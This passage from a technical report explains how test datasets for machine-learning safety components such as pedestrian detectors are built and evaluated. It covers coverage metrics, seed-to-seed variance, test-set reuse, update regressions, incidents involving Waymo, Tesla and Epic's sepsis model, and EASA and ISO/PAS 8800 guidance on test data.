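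*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) criticises programs like Domino for using a separate model to explain errors, because the explanation may have little to do with why the component failed. Its method uses components that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin" and "asymmetry" in a picture of a mole, and then derive the diagnosis from them. It groups errors by which concepts the component got wrong. The explanations are closer to the component's actual reasoning, but developers must build the component this way and supply the concepts beforehand.

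*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) recommends using a predefined list, the dimensions of the ODD, even when searching for groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly. This is because developers can collect more data for "pedestrians at night" but may not know what to do with a group that nobody can interpret. The findings are more useful as a result, but the search misses any weakness that depends on something outside the ODD description.

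A program that examines hundreds of possible groups will find some with high error rates by chance, so a team should check each suspected weakness on new images, whichever program it uses.

### Why a search for failures does not give a failure rate

A dataset built by any of these searches contains a higher proportion of failures than ordinary use does. Suppose a car maker has recorded 100,000 pedestrian encounters, and detector A missed the pedestrian in 2,200 of them, a rate of 2.2 per cent. The team does not know this rate because nobody has labelled the recordings. A program flags 5,000 encounters as suspicious, and 1,100 of these are misses, a rate of 22 per cent.

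If the team labels 500 of the flagged encounters, it will find about 110 misses, or 22 per cent, which is ten times the true rate. The figure is high because the program is good at finding failures, and a better program would produce a higher one.

The team can correct the estimate if it also labels a random sample of the 95,000 encounters that the program did not flag. The miss rate there is about 1.16 per cent, so the weighted result is

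0.05 × 22% + 0.95 × 1.16% = 2.2%

Guerriero and colleagues' program, DeepEST, relies on the same kind of correction, which works only if the team knows what share of real encounters each sample represents. Sahu and Carlan's synthetic snow scenes do not represent any known share of driving, so weighting cannot convert the 32.6 per cent miss rate into a failure probability. Their third step adds to the problem by letting a team discard new data on which the component does well.

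### How much driving a catalogue explains

Neither defect-based testing nor slice discovery measures how much a team's list of scenarios still leaves out. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes one measure of whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD, and another of whether they account for everything in the driving data, including situations missing from the catalogue.

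For the ODD, they count how often each relevant tag, such as "truck" or "changing lane right", appears in each category of scenario. With a target of n examples per combination, coverage is the average of

min(n, number of examples) ÷ n

over all combinations. Extra examples of a common combination therefore cannot make up for a shortage of a rare one.

They measure how much driving the catalogue covers by calculating the share of moments at which at least one catalogued scenario is taking place. They tested this on HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, using ten scenario categories such as following another vehicle, overtaking and merging. In the data from 109,986 vehicles, every combination of tag and category had at least ten examples, but the catalogue covered only about 75 per cent of the moments.

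In the other 25 per cent, there were no surrounding vehicles, or they did nothing that matched a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would bring coverage to 100 per cent. (The "ego vehicle" is the one from whose position the scene is described.) De Gelder and colleagues point out that a catalogue with just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100 per cent, even though it would record nothing about the other traffic.

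They therefore also count road users. Every vehicle that came within 10 metres ahead in the same lane had a main role in some scenario. Coverage dropped substantially when they included neighbouring lanes, and vehicles two lanes away never had a main role. A safety engineer can use this result to decide whether such vehicles matter, for instance because one of them might change lanes twice.

Reviewers can also apply the zero-failure rule to a list of pedestrian scenarios. If they check 2,995 randomly chosen encounters and each fits a listed scenario, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that unlisted conditions make up less than 0.1 per cent of use. Even if a detector failed every time in those conditions, its overall failure probability would then be less than 0.1 percentage points above its rate in listed conditions.

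That claim depends on how narrowly the team defines the scenarios, since an unlit lane fits a scenario called "night" whether or not anyone considered unlit lanes. The encounters must also come from a record that does not rely on the detector, because a log of the pedestrians it found would leave out those it missed.

Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, automate part of the work of checking thousands of scenes. They use 68 types of traffic conflict from a large American study of human drivers. A vision-language model learns to label scenes with these types, and a smaller model, SCOUT, learns to reproduce those labels from data the car's software has already computed. SCOUT takes about seven seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

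SCOUT had an average F1 score of 0.80 on 2,000 test scenes. F1 combines the share of SCOUT's positive labels that were right with the share of real conflicts it found, and a perfect score is 1. The reference labels came mostly from an automated process, so the score measures agreement with another program more than with human judgement.

Some of the figures for the larger model are also hard to reconcile. It reportedly matched every label in 76.2 per cent of scenes but matched only 84.5 per cent of labels overall. If both figures count all 68 labels, it must have got an average of about 44 wrong in each remaining scene, which seems implausible for a model that otherwise did well.

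SCOUT can show a company that its data contain few head-on conflicts, but it cannot report a conflict outside the 68 types. A filter also selects the scenes by signs such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision, so it might miss a scene in which a car passed a pedestrian at a safe distance without detecting her.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

A coverage measure is useful for safety only if datasets with higher coverage reveal more faults. Researchers have examined this most closely for neuron coverage, which records how many of a network's internal units a test set activates, or which ranges of their values it reaches. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every line of code.

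Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared seven neuron-coverage criteria with measures of how varied the test images are. The most successful was geometric diversity. A separate network describes each image by a row of numbers, and the rows form a matrix V. The diversity of the set is

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images described by (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second is (0.8, 0.6), which is more like the first, G falls to 0.36, and two identical images give zero.

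Ten similar errors may have the same cause, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped errors by image content and by the mistake the network made, and counted each group as one fault. They then tested whether test sets with higher scores revealed more faults, using 30 combinations of network, dataset and test-set size.

| Measure | Combinations with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
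| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 |
| Best neuron-coverage criterion | 5 |
| Worst neuron-coverage criterion | 0 |

The seven neuron-coverage criteria showed 18 significant positive correlations in 210 tests, where chance alone would produce between five and ten. This is strong evidence against using them to choose ordinary test images. Neuron coverage did better in earlier studies that used images altered to deceive a network, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider such images mostly unrealistic.

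The impressive result for geometric diversity may partly come from how it was measured. The diversity score and the grouping of errors both depend on image features, so a test set spread widely across those features will tend to cover more error groups. The experiments used small images, such as handwritten digits, and relatively small test sets. They did not show that a varied set of street scenes would reveal more of a pedestrian detector's faults.

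A newer study tested a measure closer to operating scenarios. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, examined the training data of a trajectory planner, the component that chooses a car's path. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing, and marked scenes that matched none as unknown. Each scene received the score

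competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

where coverage depends on how often the same combination of patterns appears in the training data. Braat and colleagues report that the score correlates with the planner's performance. But a planner would probably do worse in complex scenes whatever its training data contained, so the correlation does not establish that coverage itself predicts performance. To test that, researchers would have to compare scenes of similar complexity but different coverage.

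### Stopped school buses and low sun

Two investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, concern vehicles already in use. Both involve conditions that engineers could easily have listed.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped near such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, including five after the company said it had updated its software to fix the problem.

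In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because it could let a car pass a stopped school bus. Further incidents followed in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

The Atlanta car had stopped at first, so the fault may have been in deciding when to move off rather than in recognising the bus. A dataset of school bus images, however large, might not have revealed such a fault. The relevant scenarios also differ in the car's direction of approach, the position of the stop arm and whether children are still crossing.

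The public record does not show how many of these combinations Waymo had tested, or what pass mark it had set. The tests may have omitted the scenario, or the software may have passed them and then failed on the road. Calculating a failure rate from the 19 times the cars passed a stopped bus would also require the total number of stopped buses they met.

The other investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

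In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which the agency decides whether to seek a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was concerned that the software for detecting poor camera visibility had failed to detect it or had not warned drivers in time.

Fog and glare are two of the six factors in Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, so a list made by their method would have included both. A test of Tesla's warning software would need images with different amounts of glare, fog and dust, and a limit on how late the warning may come. The public record does not show whether Tesla ran such a test, how many cases it used for each condition, or how the software performed.

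## Whether a passed test stays valid

Five of the illegal school bus passes in Austin happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. An update creates a new version of a component, and the old version's test results do not automatically apply to it. Even an unchanged component can perform worse than it did in testing when its input images change slightly or when it is used in a new place. And if developers have used the same test cases many times, the result may have overstated the component's performance from the start.

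### Retraining with a different random seed

A training program usually sets a network's initial values at random and shows it the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the same code and images but different seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images, again varying only the random choices.

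They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and on heavily altered versions of those photographs. ObjectNet, another test set, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
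|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

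D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different components that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, the values β = 0.2 and D = 10 fit the early data exactly as well as β = 0.6 and D = 2. But the first pair predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second about 1.5 per cent.

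A pedestrian detector can have the same problem. If nearly everyone in the training images has both head and legs in view, a network that relies on heads may get the same test score as one that relies on legs. Only the second will have trouble detecting people whose legs are hidden behind parked cars, and the random seed may determine which network the developers get.

Some of the variation between copies is just noise from the choice of test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.149 percentage points. If each network's errors on different images were independent, chance alone would produce 0.145. The real differences in quality therefore had a standard deviation of only about

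√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points

Jordan then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet. The real differences between them were again about 0.03 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. A test result therefore carries over well to a retrained network when the test data resemble the training data, but may not when they differ.

Newer experiments support the same conclusion. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times with different seeds. The error rates of the six copies varied by 0.04 points on new recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The copy that did best on the recordings from the training source did worst on Common Voice.

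The differences also affected some speakers more than others. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between copies. The 95 per cent range that researchers would normally report for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide, because it reflects the choice of test recordings but not the seed. Using about twice as much training data, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect on most measures but did not remove it. Training for longer on the same data did not help. The main results come from one family of models and only six seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

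Researchers do not always regard such differences as a problem. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which presents a method for making image classifiers more robust, reports results for eight seeds and describes the variation as minimal. Accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 68.5 per cent on ordinary images and from 34.2 to 37.6 per cent on corrupted ones. All eight networks did better on corrupted images than the one trained without the method, which supports the paper's main claim. But the range was 11 times as wide on corrupted images as on ordinary ones, which would matter to a company that tested one of the eight networks and released another.

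Seeds also make it harder to show that an update is an improvement. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging models whose scores varied by about 1 percentage point from seed to seed. A difference had to exceed 3 points before they could be confident that one model was better, and a larger test set did not make differences of about 1 point convincing. They took the 1-point figure from studies with a few hundred cases or fewer, and expect less variation on larger datasets. The warning applies most clearly to claims about a training method. A car maker with two finished networks can compare them directly on enough cases from real use, but it cannot assume that the better one will still be better after the next retraining.

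The practical remedy is to treat every retrained network as a new component, even if the code and data are the same. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. For a pedestrian detector, these behaviours include detecting people behind parked cars and people in heavy rain.

### Small changes to the input

AIST, whose guideline defines stability as behaving as expected on inputs outside the datasets, names two ways in which a component can fall short. It may fail on an input that is far from anything in its training data, or it may change its answer because of a small disturbance, such as dirt on the lens or a tiny sticker on a road sign. AIST sets three levels of checking:

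- At level 1, developers record what they did to prevent overfitting.
- At level 2, they also add small amounts of noise to their data and record how the component performs.
- At level 3, they provide a formal guarantee of some degree of stability for inputs outside the datasets.

The lowest safety grade requires level 1, the next requires level 2, and grade 1 requires level 3. As with coverage, AIST has not yet decided what more to require for grades 2 to 4. In its level 2 requirement, AIST refers to adding noise to the training data, but its general advice is to add noise to the test data. Adding it to the test data is better, because a network may recognise a slightly noisy copy of an image it has memorised.

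Level 3 requires more than most developers can deliver, and AIST says only that methods for such guarantees might be used in future. Le and Cao (2026) found in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that these guarantees also depend heavily on the random seed. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and used a solver to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that changing any of the pixels by up to a given amount could not alter the network's answer.

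The networks' accuracy averaged 99.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of less than 0.06 points. But at one size of change, the solver succeeded on an average of 54 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation of 29 points. On pictures of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points. The solver had five minutes per image, so it may have failed on some images because it ran out of time rather than because the network was fragile.

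A team could train ten networks and release the one with the most proofs, since each proof holds for that specific network. Le and Cao object that this network may have come first by chance and may not do so on other images. They split the 100 images into halves. For the digits, networks with many proofs in one half also had many in the other, but the link was weak for the Mars pictures. The team should therefore repeat the proofs on images that were not used to choose the network.

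For larger networks, developers mostly rely on corruption tests. *AegisBench* (2026), a study of detectors that search for people from drones, traces the practice to ImageNet-C, the source of the altered photographs in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment. ImageNet-C applies a fixed set of corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, at several levels of severity. Researchers later extended the method to object detection in driving scenes.

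*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) is the largest such test of detectors so far, covering 61 of them. It scores each detector by its worst result over all corruptions at a given severity, so good performance in fog cannot make up for poor performance with motion blur. Detectors have become much more accurate on clean images over the years, but their robustness to corruption has not improved at the same rate. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that three recent YOLO versions and RT-DETR, a detector of a different design, all lost accuracy steadily as corruption became more severe.

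A team can use such a curve to find the severity at which its component drops below the pass mark. To turn that severity into a safety limit, the team has to relate it to something measurable on the road, such as the distance at which fog hides a dark coat. Flat filters may do this poorly, because real fog hides distant pedestrians more than near ones. *AegisBench* cites work in which corruptions that followed the geometry of the scene exposed failures that flat filters had missed.

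The evidence is mixed on whether artificial corruptions predict performance in real bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* concludes that they can stand in for real changes, but it made the comparison with real conditions only for models that label every pixel of an image. It tested object detectors only on artificial corruptions. For a braking system, a corruption test is an easy way to find weaknesses between road tests, but the team has to check the test against real images, as they would a simulator.

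### A new hospital or a new year

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of a component that did much worse outside its developer's tests. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, sells the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

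Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 843 of the stays with an alert, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole gap.

The model's behaviour also changed over time. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 American hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but alerts rose by 43 per cent. Many of the alerts may have been justified, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. A count of alerts shows that something has changed, but staff have to check patients' outcomes to learn whether the model has become less accurate.

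STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues reported in 2023 that the original model's performance varied among nine hospitals in the same network.

Kamran and colleagues at Michigan also found, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), that the model looked much more accurate when they included scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Like the chest drains in the X-rays, the doctors' orders were a sign that someone had already noticed the illness.

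New equipment can have the same effect as a new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Results varied more between networks on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two networks had almost identical patterns of confidence on the familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera. The researchers found the extra variation statistically significant, even with only 287 images from the new camera.

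They found a similar pattern when they applied a genetic risk score to a new population. They built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts eye pressure, and all of them performed about equally well on British people in a large medical database. A version's performance on that group had a correlation of only 0.135 with its performance on people the study classed as non-British. Choosing the version that did best on British data would therefore have done little to improve predictions for the non-British group.

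The remedy is to test at each new site before anyone relies on the component. A hospital can run a sepsis model for some weeks without showing staff its alerts, then compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, about 1,500 stays would include 100 cases. If the model caught 33 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate would be about 24 to 42 per cent, which is narrow enough to reveal a failure as large as Michigan's. A car maker can do the same in a new country by recording the detector's outputs while a person drives.

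### Using the same test cases again and again

Like a validation set, a held-out test set becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to decide what to do next. Suppose a team tests versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 200 rainy-night cases and allows up to 12 misses, as in the earlier example. A version with a true miss rate of 10 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of passing. If the team tests 20 such versions with independent results, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will pass. On average, the best of the 20 will miss about 6 per cent of the test cases, but it will still miss an average of 10 per cent of fresh cases.

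Real versions of one detector tend to miss the same people, which reduces this effect. The effect grows if developers can see which images the detector missed, because they can then tune it to those images.

Jordan tested the role of luck by splitting CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images into two halves. With enough training, the network that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half had an average lead of only 0.02 points on the second. Retraining until the score goes up therefore doesn't produce a better network. This held for test images from the same source as the training data, but on images from a different source, some networks really were better than others.

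Hoeffding's bound shows how quickly repeated use can weaken a guarantee. For a single test on 10,000 independent cases, the 95 per cent margin is 1.4 percentage points. Suppose a team tests 20 versions in turn, and each new version depends only on the results of the earlier tests. If the testers report only "pass" or "fail", about a million (2²⁰) different versions could arise along the way. A margin that holds for all of them at once is

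√(ln(2 × 2²⁰ ÷ 0.05) ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points. If the testers report the exact number of errors each time, far more versions are possible and the guaranteed margin grows to about 9.5 points. Both are worst cases that assume developers exploit everything they learn, but they show why an independent tester should reveal as little as possible.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether reuse does this much damage in practice. By then, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet images for years. The team collected 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

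Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were a little harder. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models, which had benefited most from that tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the models stayed in nearly the same order, as in the linear trends that Miller and colleagues later found, and each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones.

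The models' accuracy depended heavily on how people had selected the images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that the largest share of workers had recognised as examples of their class, the models did slightly better than on the original set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that a statistical bias in matching the two sets explained most of the original drop. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained.

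ImageNetV2 is good evidence that reusing a large public test set had done little harm to the ranking of models on it. It does not show that reuse is harmless for a rainy-night test with 200 cases, where a few lucky images can decide whether a detector passes. It also shows how hard it is to repeat a test, since even a careful attempt to rebuild the same dataset changed the scores by more than most updates do.

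### Testing each update

AIST distinguishes between components that developers retrain and test before release, such as those for automated driving, and components that keep learning during use. Components that learn during use can get worse without anyone testing them, so AIST suggests limiting the range of their outputs and being ready to restore an earlier state. If a component can injure someone, retraining and testing it before release is much easier to defend, because each test result belongs to a fixed version.

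Suppose the developers of detector A have reduced its miss rate on rainy nights from 20 to 4 per cent, so that it now meets the 10 per cent limit in all four scenarios. They then retrain it with many new images, mostly from clear days. The numbers are again invented.

| | Share of use | Misses before the update | Misses after the update | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1% | 0.6% | 10% |
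| Rainy day | 15% | 2% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Clear night | 12% | 5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Rainy night | 3% | 4% | **12%** | 10% |
| **Use-weighted miss rate** | | **1.72%** | **1.59%** | |

Per 10,000 pedestrians, the update prevents 37 misses in the first three scenarios and causes 24 more on rainy nights. The detector passed comfortably on rainy nights before the update but now fails. With 200 rainy-night cases and up to 12 misses allowed, the new version has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. A team that looked only at average accuracy would still release the update, because the average rises from 98.28 to 98.41 per cent.

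The team learns more if it runs both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version misses eight of the 200 people and the new one misses 24, including four of the original eight. The new version has then lost 20 people whom the old one found, and gained four. If the update had made no real difference, losses and gains would be about equally likely, and a standard test compares them:

(20 − 4) ÷ √(20 + 4) ≈ 3.3

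Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 1,000. The developers also have 20 images to examine, which may share a feature, such as umbrellas.

AIST warns that customers may not accept an update that fails on an input the old version got right, even if overall quality improves. Retraining nearly always changes some answers, so AIST wants developers to decide beforehand which new failures they will tolerate. For a braking system, the team might accept a few new failures to detect distant pedestrians, but none within 20 metres.

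The tested version also has to be the one that goes into the car. Developers often compress a network to fit a small onboard computer, which may round numbers differently from the machine used for training. AIST recommends that the team test software that reproduces the final device's calculations. If that is too difficult, the team should test the whole system to check that any loss of quality is acceptable.

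The team can run its internal test data after every change and keep the verification data, which developers never see, for versions it intends to release. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, also want testers to specify their cases independently of training, so that the test does not share the gaps in the developers' data. Testers would describe the operational design domain themselves, including how likely its conditions are, and derive the test cases from that description. If both groups have done their work well, the testers should be able to reproduce the developers' accuracy figures. A large difference suggests that one group has misunderstood the conditions of use.

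After release, the company has to monitor for two kinds of distribution shift. If the shares of the scenarios change, for instance because a fleet starts working at night, it can recalculate the failure probability by reweighting the existing miss rates. If the miss rate within a scenario changes, for instance because electric scooters become common, reweighting does not help and someone has to label new recordings.

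How much labelling this takes depends on the failure rate. If detector A's miss rate on clear nights doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, 200 randomly chosen clear-night encounters would contain about 20 misses instead of 10, and the company would probably notice. It would need to label about 8,000 encounters to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

A drop in the detector's own confidence can give an earlier warning that takes less work to obtain, if low-confidence detections are wrong more often. Mahin and colleagues tested this in bad weather by grouping detections by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The two figures matched most closely for the YOLO detectors among the types they tested. But a pedestrian has no confidence score if the detector draws no box around them, so the company still needs random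 recordings.

**Refreshed data.** AIST asks developers to rerun the original test data before each update and, where necessary, to renew the data by the original method. ImageNetV2 shows that reusing the same written method can still produce harder or easier cases, so the team should also run the old version of the component on any new set. If both versions score lower on the new set than the old version did on the original one, the new cases are probably harder or the roads have changed. If only the new version scores lower, the fault probably lies in the update.

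## What regulators and standards ask of test data

Developers of learned components for aircraft, cars or medical devices work with documents that differ in legal force. Laws are binding, while draft rules only show what a regulator intends. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Guidance describes the evidence a regulator expects, but a company may offer different evidence if it can defend the choice.

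As of October 2026, most of the detail on test datasets is in guidance and standards. The European Union's AI law covers test data, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### EASA's guidance for aviation

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and not definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. Many objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways a company might show that it has met them. Four objectives matter most for the makeup of a test dataset:

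- **DA-04.** The company writes down its requirements for the data, including completeness, representativeness, labelling, origin, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.
- **DM-07.** It checks the data against those requirements.
- **DM-08.** It confirms that the test set covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), with the necessary completeness and representativeness.
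- **LM-16.** It confirms that its tests are complete, which includes having evaluated performance across all pairs of ODD parameters.

EASA combines testing in proportion to use with testing across scenarios. It considers data representative if the company has sampled them independently and "according to the right distribution", meaning that each kind of case is as common in the data as in actual use. It also requires the data to cover every pair of parameters, which helps include rare combinations that a proportional sample might miss.

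The suggested checks for completeness and representativeness can conflict. To check completeness, engineers can use principal component analysis to reduce each record to two or three numbers and plot the data. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly, and suggests thinning out dense clusters or adding examples where the plot is empty. But if 70 per cent of pedestrian encounters happen on clear days, a representative dataset should have a dense cluster of clear-day images, and thinning it would bring the dataset closer to equal shares. A team can satisfy both checks by recording the true shares and weighting its results to match, though DM-08 does not specify whether a reweighted dataset counts as representative.

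Another suggested check divides the range of each parameter into intervals and counts the data points in every combination of intervals. The result depends heavily on the number of intervals. Ten parameters with three intervals each give 59,049 combinations, and a million images could supply about 17 for each. Ten intervals each give ten billion combinations, and a million images could fill at most one in 10,000. EASA leaves the company to decide how finely to divide each parameter.

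Covering pairs is far easier. The ten parameters form 45 pairs, which gives 405 combinations if each parameter has three intervals and 4,500 if each has ten. The requirement would reveal the invented detector A's weakness on rainy nights, because time of day and weather are a pair, but it could miss a weakness that depends on three parameters. EASA also sets no minimum number of cases per pair, so a company could cover every pair with far too few cases to measure a failure rate.

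EASA is stricter about keeping the test data separate. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation data. It should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example to cover conditions at the edge of what the aircraft can do. For less critical applications, EASA may accept some overlap. Banning shared data points is weak protection by itself, because consecutive video frames count as different data points even when they are almost identical.

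EASA warns that correcting the data or changing the training in response to poor test results may invalidate the test set, in which case the company needs a new, independent one. The company also has to run the test data on both the trained network and the version that will operate in the aircraft, and explain any difference in the results.

What a company must repeat after approval depends on the change:

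- If it wants to use a function approved for one airport at another, it has to examine how the ODD differs, collect data for the differences and repeat the checks on the trained network.
- If it moves to a newer version of its training software, EASA expects no new data collection but still wants those checks repeated.
- If only the onboard computer changes, the checks on the trained network stand, and the company concentrates on the version that runs on the new computer.

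EASA requires more than a test result to support a safety claim. The company has to use the test result in the safety assessment of the whole system, and the company's requirements have to include monitoring the component's performance and detecting inputs from outside the ODD. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, but acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. For now, it points companies to bounds based on a large test set.

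### Draft aviation rules

Aviation has no binding rules on AI yet, and none are likely soon. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote the draft in response to the EU's AI Act and wants to be able to extend the framework to other areas of aviation later.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the flight training industry, quotes EASA's description of the proposal. Companies would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that the training, validation and test data accurately represent the conditions it will work in. They would also have to keep the datasets independent, trace where the data came from, and watch for deviations in service. A certified system could not learn in operation. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through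 a documented process.

The NPA is general, and a second one is meant to connect it to existing aviation regulations. When the consultation opened, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. In September, Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. In its terms of reference, EASA lists many regulations that the second proposal has to fit, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, ground equipment and aerodromes.

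EASA (2026) is also revising its concept paper, and released Proposed Issue 3 in June for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more highly automated systems, including ones with no person present during the operation, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Issue 2 remains the latest final version.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation electronics in Europe. EASA's 2024 concept paper describes the standard as unfinished and says the agency expects to refine its means of compliance as the work progresses. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work does not mention a published version, so a company should check the status with SAE or EUROCAE before relying on the text.

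### Road vehicles

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard, and ISO must either convert it into one or withdraw it within a few years. ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 21448, which sorts driving scenarios into known and unknown hazards, and ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics.

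Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers treat a dataset much as they treat software. They derive its requirements from the component's safety requirements, then design, build, check and maintain it. They also analyse how flaws in the data could lead to an accident. The desirable properties of a dataset include accuracy, completeness, independence, integrity, representativeness and traceability. Data are representative if their distribution corresponds to the environment they are meant to capture, so each condition should make up the same share of the data as it does of that environment. EASA uses the term in the same sense.

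A dataset can have all these properties and still contain too few rainy nights to measure the miss rate in those conditions. Developers can avoid this only if their safety requirements set a limit on that rate, which they can use to work out how many cases they need.

### The EU's AI Act

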